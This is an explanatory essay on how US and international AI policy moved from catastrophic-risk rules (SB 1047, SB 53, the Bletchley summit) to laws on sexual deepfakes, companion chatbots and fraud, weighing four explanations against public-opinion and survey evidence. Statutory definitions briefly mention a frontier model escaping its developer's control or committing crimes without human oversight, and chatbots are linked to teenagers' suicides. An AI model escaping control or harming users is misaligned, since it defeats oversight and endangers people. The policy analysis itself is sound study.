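# How AI Policy Turned from Catastrophic Risk to Deepfakes, Chatbot Deaths and Fraud

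## The change in AI policy after 2023 and four explanations of it

AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders and international agreements that governments use to try to influence how companies build AI and how people use it. Some of it addresses materialized harm, meaning harm that AI has already done to identifiable people, such as a pupil whose classmates circulate a fake nude picture of her or a parent tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money. It also covers catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI system will cause mass death or very large damage. In 2023 heads of government gave catastrophic risk more prominence than it had ever had. Over the next two years that agenda lost much of its official backing, while American legislatures passed laws on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI), companion chatbots and fraud. Whether these two changes are connected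 is harder to establish than their timing suggests.

### The agenda of 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Because that standard changes as models improve, legislators have turned to a measurable one, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, California's frontier AI law enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

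The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Harms from separate incidents cannot be added together to meet the thresholds, so the definition would not cover a hundred separate deaths of teenagers who had talked to chatbots, or ten thousand fake nudes.

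Three events put this kind of risk on the agenda. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

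On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do dangerous things. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Two days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

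These texts all dealt with more than catastrophe. Biden's order also covered fraud, discrimination, workers' rights and the labelling of synthetic content. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned bias, privacy and deceptive media, and the Center for AI Safety said it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

State legislatures had hardly taken up frontier risk. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, many of them on particular uses such as elections, privacy and pornography. They also surveyed about 500 elected county and municipal officials in both 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The effects these officials most often expected from AI were surveillance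 (83%) and misinformation (69%). So the demand for regulation after ChatGPT's release was broad, and a good part of it concerned ordinary social harms from the start.

In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, who writes on the strategy of AI policy, argues that catastrophic risk became so prominent because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. The experts who could explain it also told them about their worries. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit after repeated meetings with safety advocates. On this account, the agenda depended on the advocates' access to a few leaders. Voters told pollsters that they approved of safety rules, but they did not rank AI safety among the issues they cared about most.

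### SB 1047 and the bills signed beside it

The most ambitious American attempt to turn the agenda into binding law was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. It also included cyberattacks on infrastructure and crimes a model committed almost autonomously, if they caused mass casualties or $500 million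 in damage. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, according to a California State Senate press release. The legislature passed it in August 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

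Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost rather than the danger they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider where a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

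The objection about size is weaker than it looks, because if small models can be dangerous too, that is as good a reason to widen the bill as to veto it. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom also signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. It drops the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases and compulsory audits. The burden on companies therefore probably mattered more to him than the choice of threshold, though his veto message isn't enough to establish his motives.

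Newsom contrasted the veto with the session's other AI bills, more than a dozen of which, he wrote, dealt with "specific, known risks". *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) puts the number signed within 30 days at 17, but its own list has 18 entries, the same count as in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. On 17 September Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes. Two days later he signed SB 926, which made it a crime to create and distribute realistic fake sexual images of a person in ways that cause serious distress, and SB 981, which required social media platforms to take reports of such images and remove them (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024). On the Sunday of the veto he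 signed two more bills, both on AI-generated sexual images of minors (Nguyễn, *California governor signs 2 bills to protect children*, 2024).

That Sunday, Newsom put off frontier legislation for a year but continued to address catastrophic risk as well as deepfakes. He signed SB 896, which required the state's emergency office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass-casualty events. He also asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help design rules for frontier models. Their working group's recommendations appear in the findings of SB 53.

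### Washington, Paris and London in early 2025

The federal reversal was more abrupt. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he issued another order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Because Trump had rescinded the whole of Biden's order, its provisions on fraud, discrimination and synthetic content ended along with the reporting rules for frontier models.

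In February France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the summit's name changed from "safety" to "action", by which the hosts meant adoption. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The British government gave national security and "global governance" as its reasons, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

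Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Parliament, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), described a remit that included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It is unclear from the letter whether the crime work took staff from the weapons work or helped protect its budget.

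Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces the same retreat through the G7, NATO and the Munich Security Conference. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not use the word "safety" or mention biological threats or deepfake fraud. Kraus attributes the retreat to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and the commercial success of AI, but notes that some of it began earlier. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when it had a promising French AI company, Mistral, to protect. Kraus does not list child safety as a cause, but the article deals mostly with international forums and covers little about state legislatures, where most American AI law originates.

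The table sets these events beside the main laws on materialized harm, and carries the sequence on to 2026.

| Date | Frontier risk | Materialized harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | |
| 17–19 September 2024 | | California laws on election and sexual deepfakes |
| 29 September 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | California laws on AI sexual images of minors |
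| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | |
| 19 May 2025 | | Take It Down Act (federal, intimate imagery) |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law | |
| 13 October 2025 | | SB 243 (California, companion chatbots) |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on frontier models | |

The heaviest losses for frontier policy came between September 2024 and February 2025, before Congress passed the Take It Down Act and California passed its chatbot law, SB 243. Those two laws cannot have caused the losses, although public alarm about the same harms may have started earlier. When frontier legislation returned in California, the governor signed it two weeks before he signed SB 243.

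### Four explanations

The displacement hypothesis is that attention to present harms reduced the attention and effort given to frontier risk. For this to be true, frontier policy must have lost some scarce resource to child safety, such as committee time, news coverage, donors' money or a governor's willingness to fight the industry. The closest thing to displacement in 2024 was Newsom's contrast between SB 1047 and the bills on "known risks".

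The rechannelling hypothesis is that people concerned with frontier risk kept pursuing their proposals through child safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a precedent familiar to campaigners, in which climate activists made a distant danger tangible by tying it to traffic fumes. It also reports that some people in AI safety want to copy them. Leicht advises against this because he expects that broad state bills and alliances with other causes would burden the safety movement with every unpopular clause its partners wrote. His warning is evidence that the strategy appealed to some people, but not that anyone adopted it.

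The independent-growth hypothesis is that child-safety laws arose from older campaigns, chiefly against social media, and took nothing from frontier-risk policy. California already had a law on election deepfakes in 2019 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), and the two bills on images of minors extended existing child pornography statutes. Leicht's explanation for such growth is that political support for addressing ordinary risks builds by itself, because each new injury strengthens the case for acting. A catastrophe may not be preceded by a similar series of warnings.

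The selective-blocking explanation is that opponents of regulation stopped frontier-risk bills but let child-safety bills pass, perhaps because child-safety bills cost them less or because nobody wants to be seen fighting them. Opponents do have the money to fight bills. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds with backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

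Each hypothesis predicts something different in four kinds of evidence.

| | Public opinion | Bill counts | Particular bills | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Worry about catastrophe falls as worry about present harm rises | Legislators introduce fewer frontier bills | Sponsors drop frontier bills, or governors point to child-safety laws as a substitute | Money and staff leave frontier work |
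| Rechannelling | The same people come to hold both worries | Bills appear that join the two subjects | Audit and incident-reporting duties migrate into child-safety bills | Frontier-risk groups sponsor or fund child-safety bills |
| Independent growth | Worry about chatbots follows worry about social media | Child-safety bills multiply whatever frontier bills do | Texts borrow from older laws on platforms and sexual images | Established children's groups lead, without frontier money |
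| Selective blocking | Support for both kinds of law stays high | Introductions of frontier bills hold up, but few become law | Frontier bills die or shrink after industry opposition, while child-safety bills pass | Companies fight frontier bills and tolerate the others |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. The share of AI bills that deal with frontier risk can fall just because legislators write more bills about other subjects, so displacement requires a fall in the number of frontier-risk bills, or at least in the effort behind each one. A frontier-risk group joining a child-safety coalition fits rechannelling, but it fits displacement equally well if the group then neglects its original work. The selective-blocking explanation fails if companies fought the child-safety bills just as hard.

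The four explanations can also all be true, in different places and years. California in September 2024 provides some evidence for three of them. The governor presented deepfake laws as the better kind of regulation, the industry had campaigned against the frontier-model bill he vetoed, and the deepfake statutes had origins that predated ChatGPT. Federal policy in January 2025 fits none of the four very well, because the new president revoked the protections against fraud and the reporting rules for frontier models at the same time.

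## Does worry about one AI risk crowd out worry about another? Theories and experiments

Concern about one AI risk can crowd out concern about another only if attention is limited. The limit might be in people's minds, so that a parent who worries about chatbots worries less about engineered pandemics. It might also be in news coverage, or in a legislature that has only so many days for hearings. Political scientists and psychologists have theories about each of these limits. The theories make conflicting predictions about what happens when a new AI harm becomes prominent, and the experiments on AI provide evidence on only some of them.

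### Theories of political attention

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that the American public's interest in a problem follows an "issue-attention cycle", largely regardless of how bad the problem is. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which also becomes confident that government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored. Finally, the issue receives little attention for a long time, though interest returns now and then.

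In Downs's fourth stage, people lose interest in a problem because it is costly and difficult to solve. Another problem is usually entering its second stage by then, and its novelty gives it a stronger claim on public attention. This resembles displacement, but interest in the first problem is already falling. The history of SB 1047 could fit that pattern, with alarm in 2023, a fight in 2024 over what the rules would cost developers, and then the veto. If so, frontier risk would have lost attention even without the newer worry about teenagers confiding in chatbots.

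Downs also anticipated something like rechannelling, writing that after a problem fades, "important aspects of it may become attached to some other problem" that has since become dominant. He added that the programmes and agencies governments create at the height of interest almost always survive. Britain's AI Safety Institute could be an example of both, since it continued under a new name with fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit.

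The cycle is an imperfect guide to AI. Downs had in mind conditions that already hurt a minority of people, such as poverty and crime. Chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes fit that description, but nobody has yet suffered the catastrophes that frontier policy aims to prevent. Downs also chose the environment as his test case, and it has remained a political issue ever since.

John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy, focused more on timing. He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that a new law becomes likely during a "policy window", when the three briefly come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), which draws on Kingdon, separates why governments take up an issue from why they adopt a particular proposal. The distinction is useful for frontier risk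 because heads of government took up the issue in 2023, but California had no frontier statute until SB 53 in 2025.

In Kingdon's theory, whoever has a bill ready when a policy window opens has an advantage. A teenager's death could therefore help frontier-risk campaigners if they had audit or incident-reporting rules that a legislator could put into a chatbot bill. It could equally help children's groups that had spent years drafting rules for social media. The theory is compatible with both rechannelling and independent growth, and researchers can tell them apart by finding out whose text legislators used.

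Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that can open a window for policy change. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, they can reveal possible future harms as well as current ones, but they work differently from field to field. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over spill-cleanup legislation. Birkland found that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were intangible, brought fewer concrete results in a field that was already highly polarised.

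If AI follows the same pattern, a fake nude or the transcript of a dead boy's conversations with a chatbot will move legislators more than a laboratory's report that a model came close to giving useful help with a weapon. Legislators would then pass many child-safety laws and few laws on frontier AI, even if worry about one risk did not crowd out worry about the other. The comparison has limits, because an oil spill damages a whole coast at once, while a single suicide becomes a political event only if parents, lawyers or journalists make it one.

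The strongest theoretical support for displacement comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory of punctuated equilibrium seeks to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* bases the theory on the observation that "attention spans are limited in governments just as they are in people". Legislatures leave most subjects to specialised committees, which can work on many of them at the same time. Large changes tend to happen when a subject reaches the leadership or the full chamber, which can handle only a few subjects at once. On this theory, a chatbot bill should do little to hold back a frontier bill while both are in committee, but more once both need floor time or a governor's backing.

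### Worry in individual minds

Psychologists have proposed a similar limit on how much individuals can worry, so that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. If this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds for AI risks, people who read about chatbot deaths should become less concerned about catastrophe.

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person in trouble than to statistics about many. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, became widely known after news reports linked their suicides to chatbots. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to name. The effect could explain why child safety attracts more concern than frontier risk, but it would reduce concern about frontier risk only if people also had a finite pool of worry.

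Distant risks can also be made concrete. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, with a language model suggesting continuations as they type. In an experiment with 1,007 people, one group wrote about a medical appointment delayed by cuts to research training, a second read a prepared story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated. Another experiment, with 894 people, used the same design for a cyberattack on satellites.

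In both experiments, writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than the prepared story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with the prepared story, it also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but an attack on satellites is about as remote from most people's lives as the dangers in SB 53, so some of frontier risk's disadvantage may come from the way campaigners present it.

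### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct evidence on crowding out comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments on a total of 10,800 people, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

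In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

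The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value corrects for testing many hypotheses, which turns up some differences by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Coefficient | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
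| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

People who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause it. Their concern about immediate harm did not fall consistently, and in the first study they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Only one result looks like crowding out. In the second study, they rated the impact of immediate risks lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce this result. Its coefficient is slightly positive, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval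 of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study.

These results are evidence against a finite pool of worry, at least over the few minutes a survey takes. They are much less informative about attention, because participants didn't have to choose among the risks and could rate them all highly, and because reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for two years.

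Testing the displacement hypothesis also requires measuring the opposite effect, that of news about present harm on concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi could have measured it, since one group read only about immediate risks and everyone in the third study also rated existential risks. They chart every group's ratings but don't estimate this effect in the text of the article. Their data are in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate it.

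News of present harms may not affect worry about extinction in the same way that news about extinction affects worry about present harms. Participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and many people have some experience of biased or false information, so a few headlines about extinction may not change their views of those harms much. The headlines did shift their views on extinction, and other headlines might reverse that shift. Or news of present harm might make people more suspicious of AI in general, which would raise both worries. The fieldwork also ended months before Setzer's death became national news. A better test today would be to show some participants a report of a suicide linked to a chatbot, then have all participants divide a fixed sum of money between child safety and catastrophic risk.

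### The distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi were testing a complaint that critics often made in 2023. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee included child sexual exploitation material among near-term security risks, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

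*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets the complaint out as a formal argument to examine each step. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the group is connected to one side of the dispute.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI causes today has two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harm.

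Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise:

- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and made people worry about the future at the same time.
- **Executives.** Academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement too. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy debates, and they usually played risks down.
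- **Company messages.** They find little evidence that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's Gemini produced inaccurate and biased images in 2024, the company took the feature offline. Frightening people about future products would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.
- **Legislation.** Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud, and Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk.

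They also question the second premise, because attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had grown or held steady while talk of existential risk increased. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might tell developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing about existential risk.

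The reply on investment is persuasive. The reply on executives is weaker, because they already had power but the extinction debate may still have given them more. There is some independent support from Sweden on the state of public debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) classified 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers, from a search that ran to October 2023. It found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, even as warnings of extinction became prominent. The sample is small, and academics wrote 31 of the articles while politicians wrote 14.

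Swoboda and colleagues use Newsom's veto to show that fear of catastrophe did not stop politicians from acting on present harm. But the veto also fits the reverse hypothesis, that attention to present harm displaces attention to catastrophe. A critic could reverse the distraction argument and say that child safety gives companies modest rules they can support and gives legislators something to show voters, which delays rules for frontier models. The reply that attention is not always zero-sum would apply to this version too. To establish the reversed argument, the critic would need reason to think that Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if there had been no deepfake bills on his desk.

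The two kinds of risk may also be causally connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can magnify other existential risks. If so, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This is more plausible for misinformation, which could weaken a government's response to a pandemic, than for fake nude pictures.

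### Children and extinction as campaign messages

Some people who want rules on catastrophic risk have concluded that they should talk to the public about other things. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have failed to create a lasting public movement, and that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper advocates a strategy as well as reporting research.

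A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

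Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

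The difference between weapons and extinction matters for frontier policy because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with weapons of mass destruction, so a campaigner could defend much of the law without mentioning extinction. The test is less useful as evidence that one worry displaces another. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one about children could only do well if others did badly. Campaigners can use the ranking to choose a message, but people who preferred the one about children may have been just as worried about extinction as before.

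Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

Their data on Google searches may be more revealing. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023 with news coverage of a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 with coverage of Setzer's, and in August 2025 with coverage of Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the coverage of Raine. Searches for extinction also rose in August 2025, the opposite of what one would expect if people had a finite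 pool of worry. But search counts are volatile and may reflect curiosity more than concern.

The case for campaigning first on everyday harms depends on how legislators respond to public pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about chatbot suicides will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risk. They think campaigners would have to make that connection deliberately. Otherwise reform might stop at age restrictions or parental controls, which could calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. That would be a form of displacement, because public interest in AI would fall before legislators got to frontier models.

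### Polls on the two worries

Large shares of the public tell pollsters they have both kinds of worry, but AI is a low priority for most people. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship. Respondents still ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

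The same paper reports that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls. It also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% of Americans worried that AI could stir up political chaos, and two-thirds feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions.

Two worries can be similarly common in a group without being held by the same people. In the segment of its sample that Seismic calls World Guardians, 57% worried about AI making decisions in war and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. The share holding both worries could be anywhere from 6% to 49%.

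People's responses also depend on what they are asked to compare. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing human extinction a priority and thought society should devote far more resources to it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. The studies were about extinction in general, but they suggest that the low score in the message test came partly from competition with jobs and children rather than indifference.

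Campaigns have also begun to combine the two worries. In 2026 IPPR, a British think tank, described a growing anti-AI coalition that included protests over extreme risks and movements for children's safety.

### Two worries and one committee

Individuals can easily worry about two things at once, but legislators have to decide which bill to take up next. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) describes a "serial shift", in which an institution must go from handling many issues at once to concentrating on one before it can make a decision. Choosing an issue also means choosing the advocates and conflicts that come with it. If a committee chair takes up a chatbot bill, the committee hears from parents and child-safety groups. People who want to talk about biological weapons have to wait or connect their concerns to children.

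Hoes and Gilardi surveyed members of the public, and evidence about individuals cannot settle whether one risk displaces another in a legislature's agenda, in funding or in the work of regulators.

In 2025, California legislators passed both the catastrophic-risk law SB 53 and the chatbot law SB 243. But California has a full-time legislature, and SB 53's sponsors could build on a bill that it had already debated at length. A state whose legislators meet for only a couple of months a year might find it harder to pass both kinds of law. California's example also doesn't show whether SB 53 would have been stronger with less competition for legislators' time. Detecting that kind of displacement requires looking at which bills legislators introduced, which they dropped, and what they removed from the ones they passed.

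## Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, was Congress's first major law against a harmful use of AI. It covers nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person published without consent, whether photographs or AI fakes. The Act made publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It passed a few months after frontier-risk policy lost its backing in Washington, so it is an obvious case for examining whether concern about deepfakes displaced concern about catastrophic risk.

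### How nudify tools work

A "nudify" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into one in which they appear naked. Most current tools use an image-generating model trained on a very large number of pictures, including pornography. The software marks the clothed area, and the model replaces it with an invented body that matches the pose, skin tone and lighting. The face stays the same, so anyone who knows the victim will recognise her. Other tools put the victim's face onto a performer in an existing video, or use a couple of dozen photographs of her to adapt a model so that it can generate her in any scene.

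When a Reddit user popularised the word "deepfake" in late 2017, making one took hundreds of pictures of the target, a good graphics card and time, and most victims were actresses. In 2019 an app called DeepNude needed only a single photograph, though its creator withdrew it within days. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download and modify, and services like DeepNude became cheap to build. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 and counted 200 million visits to the sites in six months.

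Making sexual deepfakes does not require a frontier model. The image models used for them fall far below the compute thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53, and some run on a home computer. SB 1047 would not have stopped a teenager from making a fake nude, and a law on fake nudes does nothing about biological weapons, so neither can replace the other in preventing harm, even if a legislator could treat them as substitutes politically.

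### The cases and the counts

In October 2023, pupils at schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used such tools on pictures of their classmates. Two of the victims, Elliston Berry in Aledo and Francesca Mani in Westfield, both 14, later campaigned for new laws. Berry's family said that Snapchat left the images up for about nine months, until the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, intervened. That experience helps explain the 48-hour deadline. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes a hearing in June 2024 at which students' families called for federal action.

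A much more famous case came in January 2024, between the school cases and the hearing, when fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew about 47 million views before the company suspended the account. X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue.

Politicians most often cite three counts of the abuse, which measure quite different things. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. It also found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts check each item, so false alarms should be rare. But a report is a web page, which might hold one image or thousands, and the charity searches for material itself, so some of the increase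 could come from more searching. The figures would rarely include a fake nude that pupils share on Snapchat.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports that American technology companies must file when they find child sexual abuse material. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The 2025 figure is almost useless as a measure of deepfakes. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of those reports came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images while scanning data it was gathering to train AI models. Amazon said it had set its filter to catch too much rather than too little.

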